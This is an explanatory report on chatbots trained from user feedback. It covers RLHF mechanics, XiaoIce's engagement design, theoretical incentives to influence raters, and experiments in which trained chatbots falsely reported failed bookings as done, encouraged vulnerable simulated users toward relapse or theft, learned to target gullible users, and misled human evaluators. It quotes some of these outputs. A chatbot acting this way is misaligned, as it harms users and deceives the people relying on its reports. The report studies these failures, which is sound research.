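# Chatbots that learn from user feedback: emotional connection, its benefits and its risks

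## How chatbots learn from the people who use them

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in text or speech. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further to give useful replies. Some chatbots, like ChatGPT, are general assistants. Others are companion apps, which companies sell as a friend, a partner or a character to talk to.

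The companies behind both kinds of chatbot watch how people respond. User feedback here means any signal from users that a developer uses to judge or change a chatbot's replies. It raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how feedback changes the chatbot, such as whether it becomes warmer or more flattering. The second is how the chatbot then affects the person using it. Evidence on one question doesn't necessarily settle the other, since a chatbot could become far more affectionate without changing its users much.

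### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives on purpose. For instance, users of the companion app Replika can give a message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company uses those votes to train its model. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as a rating. MiniMax, which runs the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, trains on how long people stay and on patterns in their use of a "regenerate" button, which produces a different answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, add other possible signals, such as whether the user keeps talking or comes back the next day. They also call a heart emoji implicit, but this report counts it as explicit because the user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart.

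Explicit ratings are scarce. On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Data on users' behaviour is plentiful but harder to interpret. MiniMax noticed that users press regenerate especially often at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love. They keep trying for their own "perfect moment", so a press there doesn't necessarily mean that the reply was bad.

People also give feedback in words. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of messages, the user retried a request with a correction or comment. Just over 1% of messages were praise.

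User feedback is noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of replies, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where they had first called one reply slightly better. The sample is small, but the result suggests why developers average many ratings rather than rely on any single one.

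Researchers disagree about how useful users' comments are for improving chatbots. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the content of these comments improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute part of the problem to the AI judges that score such experiments. They asked models to revise real replies with and without the user's complaint. The larger of two models resolved the complaint 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not, yet the AI judge often preferred the revision made without it. Their measure of whether a complaint was resolved agreed only weakly with a human check on real conversations, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

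### Training the shared model

Developers can use feedback in three ways: they can train the shared model on it, use it to choose between replies or versions, or store it so that the chatbot can adapt to one person. Training is the most complicated. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic method. Developers train a language model to follow requests, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

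Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with a system called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how people will rate a reply. Given a conversation and a reply, it returns a number, r. In the standard version for comparisons, the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

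σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as well as they can. Thumbs and hearts usually come without a second reply to compare, so there the reward model can estimate directly how likely a reply is to earn one.

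The next step is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce replies that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the language model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely and replies like the lower-rated ones less likely. Nobody has to read the replies at this stage, because the reward model, which learned from people's ratings, scores them instead.

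A company normally combines several signals, for correctness and safety as well as for what users like. In simplified form, training then looks for the model that maximises

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … − β × (distance from the starting model),

where each w is the weight on one signal and β sets how strongly training discourages drift. The weights matter as much as the signals. A thumbs signal that does little harm at a low weight can pull the model towards agreeableness at a higher one, or when other changes weaken whatever was holding it back; OpenAI thinks something like this happened in a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

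A reward model learns which replies people liked, but not why. Consoling words to someone in grief and an empty compliment can both earn a thumbs-up, so training on these ratings can produce more of either. Replika concedes that its votes can favour likability over accuracy, since users upvote replies that agree with them and the model learns to agree more. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the measured signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

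All users share one set of model parameters, so this kind of training changes the chatbot for everyone, including people who have never given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is awkward when the feedback reflects a personal preference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to filter for complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 48% passed.

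The average also depends on whose preferences it includes. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 85% leaned towards a serious, formal tone and 5% towards a casual, friendly one. Users of a companion app might well prefer the casual tone.

Preference training is now only one of the methods developers use to finish a model. Lambert's textbook also covers others, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, which makes it a natural place to look for changes in warmth. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports that companion platforms rarely disclose what their training rewards, so outsiders can seldom examine it.

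### Paid annotators and users

InstructGPT learned from about forty contractors who had passed a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this fits the model to the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers, not to human values in general. Annotators follow guidelines and typically see two or more replies side by side, all answering a request that somebody else wrote. They can take their time and check facts, but they cannot see what the person asking needed or what happened afterward.

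Users know why they asked a question and how the answer made them feel, and they may later learn whether the advice worked. But they usually see only one reply, with no alternative to compare it to, and may be unable to tell whether it is true. If they rate it at all, they do so in the mood the conversation left them in. A common compromise is to have an outsider judge the reply while imagining being the user. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), researchers collected both users' and outsiders' judgments of the same dialogues, because it was unclear whether either reflected what users prefer.

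For emotional connection, the most important difference between annotators and users is how much information the model has about the person rating its reply. It normally has none about an annotator, while a user may have spent months telling the chatbot about a divorce or a fear of being alone. The model can use this information to tailor its reply to the user, which is often what makes the reply helpful, but it can also use it to influence the user. Feedback gaming, which is reward hacking in which the model influences the person who gives the rating, has much more opportunity to develop when that person is also the one in the conversation. An annotator may believe a confident falsehood, but the model has no relationship with the annotator to exploit.

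### Choosing between replies and versions

Feedback can also change the replies users see without further training of the language model. On the smallest scale, the system writes several candidate replies to a message, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The same reward model may score replies for every user, but each choice affects only one conversation.

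Companies also choose between whole versions of a chatbot. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions, compares the results, and may then release the winner to everyone. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and their patterns of use.

Until mid-2024 MiniMax relied heavily on such tests, judging versions by measures such as time spent and number of turns. The tests often took a week or more. The habits of long-term users also complicated them, because these users often felt that a new model, even a better one, violated their character's voice. The company now screens versions on simulated conversations and trains on user signals in a loop. It collects the signals, filters out biased or poor ones, trains and releases a model, and then collects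 signals from that release.

Choosing between versions can change a chatbot in the same direction as training does. If the warmer of two versions wins every month for a year, the chatbot ends up a good deal warmer, even if nobody at the company intended this.

### Adapting to one person

The remaining method changes a chatbot's replies for one user only, without changing the shared model. A language model's reply depends on all the text it is given, so a developer can supplement the user's latest message with notes from earlier conversations, such as the user's name, a recent bereavement or a preference for short answers. Products usually call this memory. Jin and colleagues have a model summarise each user's preferences from past conversations, supply the summary when the chatbot replies, and keep it up to date.

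Their system also combines the routes. Its reward model also receives the summary, so it gives an answer full of statistics a higher score for someone who likes numbers. Training on those scores changes the shared model, partly by teaching it to use whichever summary it receives.

Some users adapt the chatbot themselves. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts about the companion app Character.AI, found 1,441 that described ways of training a character, about 6% of all the posts examined. People wrote a paragraph of traits, supplied sample dialogue, or edited a reply to bring the next one closer to what they wanted. One warned that a user who sends only single-sentence answers will get the same back. These are users' beliefs about what works, though they fit the way a language model draws on the text before it. OpenAI has also seen memory make chatbots'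 flattery and agreement worse in some cases.

### XiaoIce and the long conversation

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, years before ChatGPT. Its designers, Zhou, Li and colleagues, wanted users to form long-term emotional connections with it, and they measured success by the average number of conversation turns per session (*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, 2018). That average rose from 5 in the first version to 23 by 2016 and stayed there. In their own user study, conversations between humans averaged 9 turns. By July 2018 they counted 660 million users.

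"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" describes the system in terms of reinforcement learning: at each turn XiaoIce picks a reply or a skill, the user's response supplies a reward, and the goal is to maximise the expected number of turns per session. Its developers actually worked by trial and error, running many A/B tests, and left a unified reinforcement learning system to future work. XiaoIce was shaped mostly by their selection of the versions that tested best, though it also used stored profiles of its users' age, interests and personality.

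The designers tied empathy closely to keeping people talking. Human labellers scored candidate replies from 0 to 2, where 0 meant that the reply would probably end the conversation and 2 meant that it was empathetic and would probably keep the conversation going. When a user complained of stomach pain, a reply asking whether they had drunk hot water scored 1, while one inviting them to chat as a distraction scored 2. Another component looked for signs of boredom and changed the subject. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues print, these signs included the user saying they were going to bed. The component added half a turn per session in a month-long test.

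A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation. To discourage such tricks, the designers averaged conversation length over one to six months, reasoning that people would not return to a bot that kept using them. This is a reasonable safeguard against tricks that annoy people, but not against tricks that people enjoy or find hard to resist, because those would also raise the long-run average.

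The longest text session with XiaoIce in China ran to 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper on the chatbot, presents such sessions as evidence of its value in people's daily lives. In the later paper, Zhou and colleagues report the session again, but add that they introduced a 30-minute timeout to protect users' health. They warn that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, which no human can match, might leave people addicted. They also print a long conversation with a woman after a break-up and conclude that it helped her regain her confidence. This is possible, but it is the designers' own reading of one transcript.

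### Attachment, dependence and other distinctions

The length of a 23-turn session doesn't show whether it was a comfort, a habit or a wasted evening. Distinguishing these cases requires more precise terms.

Attachment is the bond a user feels with a chatbot, which researchers measure, for example, by sadness at parting. It is not harmful in itself. Someone may be fond of a companion chatbot, miss it when the app shuts down, and still sleep well, see friends and check its medical claims. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot to feel or function well, and being distressed when it is unavailable. Dependence often comes with attachment but can occur without it. For example, a man who cannot fall asleep without a nightly calming chat may feel no attachment to the chatbot.

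Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. An assistant that praises a weak business plan is sycophantic even if the user dismisses the praise, feels no bond with the assistant and changes nothing. Manipulation is influencing a person by exploiting a weakness or hiding relevant facts rather than by giving reasons. For example, a chatbot might answer "goodnight" by hinting at a secret it will tell only now. Curiosity may then keep a first-time user up, even without flattery or a bond. This is manipulation even if nobody planned it, because the definition concerns how the influence works, and training can produce tactics that no designer wrote.

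Misplaced trust is relying on a chatbot more than its accuracy, or its care for the user's interests, warrants. It can occur without flattery, manipulation or repeated use, such as when a curt assistant confidently states the wrong dose of a drug and the user believes it.

Connection refers to what the user feels and the warmth the chatbot expresses, both of which researchers can observe or ask about. Seven weeks into one user's conversations with XiaoIce, the chatbot explained its quick replies by saying, "For you, I'd like to do everything." The user said he had never had such a feeling before. The studies of users and their chatbots do not show what, if anything, the system feels. Replika tells its customers that its model has no emotions, but this is a company's statement, not a research finding.

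## What theory and simulated users predict

A chatbot can earn higher ratings by giving better replies or by influencing the people who rate them. By 2024, researchers had argued on theoretical grounds that training on approval rewards such influence, and in experiments, chatbots trained on simulated users had learned to exert it. Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed some of these findings, shown that others apply more narrowly, and cast serious doubt on the main experiment with human raters.

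### The incentive argument

Training reinforces whatever earned a good rating, so a chatbot that wins a thumbs-up by flattering a user or hiding a mistake will flatter users or hide mistakes more often. The chatbot doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. But it happens only if some replies win approval without serving the user, and the model produces them often enough for training to reinforce them.

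One reason to expect such replies is that users rate a reply within minutes, while the consequences of its advice may take months to appear. Someone who is told that one more drink will do no harm may feel relieved and give a thumbs-up that night. This reasoning fails if the harm comes before the rating, or if the developer uses a slower measure and the harm drives people away. It also fails for people who like a frank answer as soon as they read it.

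Users also see only part of what the system does. A chatbot that books flights, for example, works through software the user never sees. Deception helps the chatbot's ratings only until somebody discovers it, and a traveller with a fictitious booking will find out at the airport. The premise is therefore weak where mistakes come to light quickly and affect later ratings. It is stronger in conversations about feelings and relationships, where nobody may ever check a chatbot's claim that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault.

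The remaining premise is that the system can change what the user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what follows if it can. The usual theory gives a person one fixed set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues instead let a person's ratings depend on a state, θ, which covers the beliefs, emotions and tastes that affect their judgement, and they let the system's actions change that state. A system that collects ratings as it goes along then tries to maximise

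r(θ₁, a₁) + r(θ₂, a₂) + … + r(θ_H, a_H),

where a is the system's action at each step, θ is the user's state at that moment, and H is the number of steps that count. The system can raise this total by choosing better actions for the user as they are. It can also raise it by moving the user into a state that rates its actions more generously.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so turns him into someone who enjoys them, so it gains 100 points each time after that. Over three or more steps, the system scores highest by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about a user who can move from one state to another but not back. If the best long-run average rating is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the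 change.

Shortening the system's horizon would protect Bob, because a system that optimizes only for the next rating gains nothing from accepting the initial loss. But a short horizon would also encourage clickbait, which pleases people at once and erodes their trust later. A longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, which is partly why YouTube explored one for its recommendations. No single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

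Real people's preferences may be much firmer than Bob's, and a chatbot trained to optimize only one or two turns ahead may never learn to persuade people slowly. Carroll and colleagues offer their examples as proof that such failures can occur, but they don't estimate how often. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that people welcome, since a good therapist or teacher also changes what people want.

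This makes it hard to write a better objective. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in which of the user's judgements count, such as those at the start, at each moment or at the end. Each objective either rewarded some objectionable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. For example, a therapy chatbot that honoured the user's initial wishes could go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought after the user had begun to question them.

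### A worked example

The incentive doesn't require most users to be vulnerable. In an invented example, a chatbot can either reply candidly or validate users by telling them that what they want to do is fine. Of all users, 98% approve a candid reply with probability 0.7 and a validating one with probability 0.5. The other 2% approve a candid reply with probability 0.2 and a validating one with probability 0.9.

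| Policy | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour for everyone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.690 |
| Validation for everyone | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.508 |
| Validation for the 2% only | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.704 |

The policy that earns the highest ratings validates only the vulnerable 2% of users and is candid with everyone else. Validating everyone would lower ratings sharply, so a developer might wrongly conclude that user feedback protects candour. Compared with candour for everyone, the highest-rated policy raises average approval by just 1.4 percentage points, yet it gives the vulnerable group validation instead of candour. An A/B test with about 17,000 ratings of each version would detect a gain of this size roughly four times in five, but the company would learn where the gain came from only by breaking down the results by type of user.

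The chatbot doesn't need to identify the vulnerable users reliably. Suppose the conversation so far gives a probability q that a user belongs to the 2%. Candour then scores 0.7 − 0.5q on average and validation scores 0.5 + 0.4q, so validation scores higher once q exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. Nearly four in five users just above that threshold would have preferred the candid reply.

All this assumes that something in the conversation gives vulnerable users away, and that training can find the targeted policy in the first place.

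### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a chatbot on user feedback can lead it to manipulate and deceive users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been safety-trained, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot held a new batch of conversations and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both. They repeated this with each updated version until approval stopped rising.

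They built four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or an urge to steal, and wanted permission to give in to it. The chatbot learned to give that permission. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot praised the plan and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

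In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and the booking software always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when told about it. The trained chatbot often said the booking had gone through. At other times it kept asking for details without mentioning the failure, or suggested the trip might be a bad idea.

In the action-advice setting, simulated users were wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or neglecting their medication. After getting the chatbot's advice, they decided what to do and continued the conversation. The researchers made the harmful choice feel good in the short term, which raised the later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users made the harmful choice. In the last setting, users asked political questions that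 revealed their own views. The chatbot already tended to agree with users, and training made it endorse even the most extreme opinions.

Williams and colleagues were surprised that these behaviours appeared within a few rounds, because the original model almost never showed them outside the action-advice setting and the method relied on random variation to find better-scoring replies. They saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the Llama model.

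In most of these runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also mixed "gameable" users, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, with users who preferred proper advice. The chatbot received notes describing each gameable user as gullible or overdependent on it and each of the others as independent. As in the worked example, the chatbot learned a targeted policy, even when only 2% of users were gameable. It encouraged those users' harmful plans and advised everyone else appropriately.

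A note saying that someone is gullible makes targeting easy, so the researchers tried other cues with equal numbers of gameable and other users. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the gameable users faster than it had with the note. The word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. When both groups sent identical opening messages, the chatbot had to rely on how the conversation developed and made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

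Earlier researchers used "feedback tampering" to mean influencing the people who give the ratings. Williams and colleagues chose "feedback gaming" because their chatbots mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, while "tampering" suggests a deeper, more lasting change in the user. Their experiment therefore supports the premises about short-sighted ratings and hidden actions, but doesn't test whether a chatbot would learn to convert someone like Bob. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show much.

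They also prompted the trained chatbots to write out their reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the chatbots almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. In one case, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. The chatbot wrote that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", then told him to take the drug. This is weak evidence that the chatbot was planning anything, because the prompt pushed it hard to state its motives and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

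### Tests and safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one. Another measures whether its feedback on a poem or argument becomes more positive when the user says they like the piece. In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences and is scored on how offensive its language is. The harmful chatbots often did about as well as the original model, and when 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared.

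The likely reason is that nothing in these tests resembles an insecure person asking a chatbot therapist for permission to relapse. But the harmful behaviour carried over easily from the training situations to new topics within the same setting, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a chatbot trained only on action advice also lied about bookings. A language model that judged replies to the training situations themselves could recognise open encouragement of harm, but it often missed subtle steering. Outside evaluators wouldn't normally have access to those situations.

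The researchers then tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training, making up as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The safety examples may have taught it to behave safely in situations like those in the tests, while the simulated feedback kept rewarding different behaviour in therapy conversations.

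The other safeguard was a filter that used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each conversation and keep harmful ones out of the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. This happened even though the judge could see the software errors and had instructions to treat hiding them as deception.

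In the booking and action-advice settings, the filter failed mainly because the judge missed subtle steering. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the bad conversations and the rest looked fairly mild, but the chatbot still learned to produce clearly harmful replies. A filter removes the worst examples, but the more indulgent of the remaining ones still get higher ratings, and repeated training can make a chatbot's replies much more extreme than any example it was trained on.

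### How far the simulation can be trusted

The most obvious weakness of the experiment is that the users were language models told what to like, so it can't show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues accept this but reply that the result needs only a small minority of such people. That is a good answer to doubts about the typical user, but only ratings from real users in risky conversations can show how large the minority is and whether a chatbot could recognize its members from their messages.

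Real users also give feedback far less often than the simulated users, who scored every conversation. On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand gets a heart. If 2% of users are vulnerable and they write and rate as often as everyone else, a million messages would yield only about 20 hearts from them. A large company has far more than a million messages, and its reward model can generalise from few examples, but a real system would still have much less to learn from than the simulated one did. Implicit feedback, which is plentiful, might make up the difference.

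The settings are also artificial. Williams and colleagues concede that booking software doesn't always fail and that harmful choices don't reliably make people happier with a chatbot. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible circumstances, not to estimate how often it would. The experiment does show this, but its percentages shouldn't be read as a forecast for any product.

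The 2024 models were small, which leaves open whether larger ones would behave better. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, leaving out booking. Half of their simulated users were gameable. Larger models tended to exploit gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in action advice (0.81) and politics (0.72).

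To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually changed the action-advice setting to resemble the therapy one. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and more exploitation. The pattern came close to the one in therapy only when they also described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem better both at following explicit cues to be careful and at detecting from a user's writing style that the user wants validation. An ordinary assistant has no therapist role to make it careful, and it learns about its users mostly from what they write.

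Safety training reduced exploitation. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Training can reinforce only the replies a model produces, and safety training makes harmful ones rare. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to each message, so a harmful reply had to be fairly common to have much effect. Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from a pool of 160 conversations, which gave unusual replies a better chance of being reinforced. Williams and colleagues had expected manipulation to emerge whatever the training method, but these results make that expectation look too strong.

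Some harmless behaviours also scored well in the later experiment. In both advice settings, asking the user a question raised predicted satisfaction. But refusals, words of caution and referrals to a professional lowered it, even though a person in trouble often needs them. The simulated ratings are a weak point because they agreed poorly with a second language model's ratings.

A related experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over customers, voters and social media audiences, who were again simulated. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

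### The check with human evaluators

Williams and colleagues defended their simulation by citing a study with real people. They reasoned that because annotators are strangers to the model, they are harder to game than users, so if training taught models to mislead annotators, the risk with users should be at least as great.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. They used two reward models for the question task. One predicted people's judgements in this kind of task, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, chosen to imitate the quick checks that people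 tend to make.

They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether answers were correct. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students ten. Training raised the share of answers that people accepted by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct. People also became worse at catching mistakes:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
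|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and with the trained programming model they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't simply getting careless. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder cases. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

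*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead. Carroll had also co-led the study with simulated users, so the criticism didn't come from an opponent of the idea. In the question-answering task, the software cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. Under those conditions, training could hardly reward truth, but it could still reward arguments that sounded good.

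Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models enough of the text. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle long passages and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little but didn't trade accuracy for reward as the original had, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result.

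Their replication tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They found a milder form of the issue in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they didn't establish how much this affected the results. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information was part of the design, because people who judge answers in real life often can't check everything either.

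This reply is partly right. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the study still shows that a model without the facts can learn to persuade people who have little time to check. Emotional conversations can be similar, since a chatbot usually gets only one side of a quarrel and the user rates its response. But the study no longer supports the broader claim that standard training misleads people even when the model could have learned to answer correctly. This removes much of the human evidence that Williams and colleagues relied on. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that production systems trained on user feedback have already gone wrong in this way. Reward hacking has since appeared in Meta's live system too.

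### When training increases agreement

Whether training on ratings makes a chatbot more sycophantic depends on how the ratings are distributed across its possible replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put this in exact form. Suppose that a user states a false belief and the untrained model agrees with probability p. Idealised training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(kr), where r is its reward and k is the strength of training, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The new probability of agreement is

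p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀),

where m₁ is the average of e^(kr) among the replies that agree and m₀ is its average among those that don't. Agreement increases only if m₁ is larger than m₀. With gentle training, this just means that agreeing replies have the higher average reward. With strong training, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can tip the balance even if the average one scores badly.

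The formula helps explain why safety training can protect a model at first but eventually fail. Suppose, for illustration, that m₁ is 1.5 times m₀. After one round of training, a model that agrees 20% of the time will agree about 27% of the time, while one that starts at 1% will reach only 1.5%. If the same advantage applies in ten successive rounds, the second model will agree about 37% of the time, though a developer who checked only the first round would see almost no change.

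Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and for each they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Learning from human preferences can therefore make a model more honest on some questions and less honest on others.

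Those reward models learned from people's preferences in general, and the test covered factual questions rather than feelings. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias toward agreement grows when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person is likely to share the mistaken belief. User feedback nearly always comes from the person who wrote the message.

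## What live tests on real users found

Experiments with simulated users can show that a chatbot might learn to please people at their expense, but finding out what happens in a product requires real users. A/B tests assign users to versions at random, so a clear difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the version. Companies run these tests constantly but rarely publish the results. Three have disclosed enough to compare what they rewarded with what resulted: Chai Research, which runs a companion app; Meta, which has described two separate projects; and OpenAI, which had to explain a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

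### Chai and the next message

Chai's app let people talk with chatbots that played friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to get people to talk for longer and come back more often. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They had first trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland.

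Paying contractors to rank replies is slow and expensive, so the team inferred from users' behaviour whether each reply was engaging. One method labelled a reply 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it and 0 otherwise, and K = 2 worked best. Another labelled a reply 0 if the user pressed the regenerate button to get a new one. The team also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

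A second, much smaller language model learned to predict these labels. Its score for the chatbot's reply rᵢ was

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, u₁ … uᵢ, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁),

which is the probability that the reply earns a positive label y, given the user's messages u and the chatbot's earlier replies. The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with one of the chatbot's replies. More data helped more than a bigger reward model did: ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5.

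The app used R to choose among N drafts of each reply, leaving the chatbot's own parameters unchanged. N was usually 4. Raising it to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but every extra draft takes computing time and can slow the reply. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

In the most informative test, Irvine and colleagues gave four groups of new users different versions of a chatbot for 30 days. One group's version had no reward model, and the table compares the other three groups with that group.

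| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Use of the regenerate button | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The team assumed that captivating replies would both lengthen conversations and bring people back. The results partly contradict this, since the label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Perhaps some replies keep a person typing for a few more minutes without giving them a reason to return, while a reply bad enough to regenerate puts them off the app. The test can't confirm that explanation. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between the second and third versions may be due to chance.

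In their abstract, Irvine and colleagues report that conversations grew up to 70% longer and say this translates into retention more than 30% higher. But the largest gain in length in their detailed results is only about 54%, and the version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by 17%. The paper still has placeholders for a few figures.

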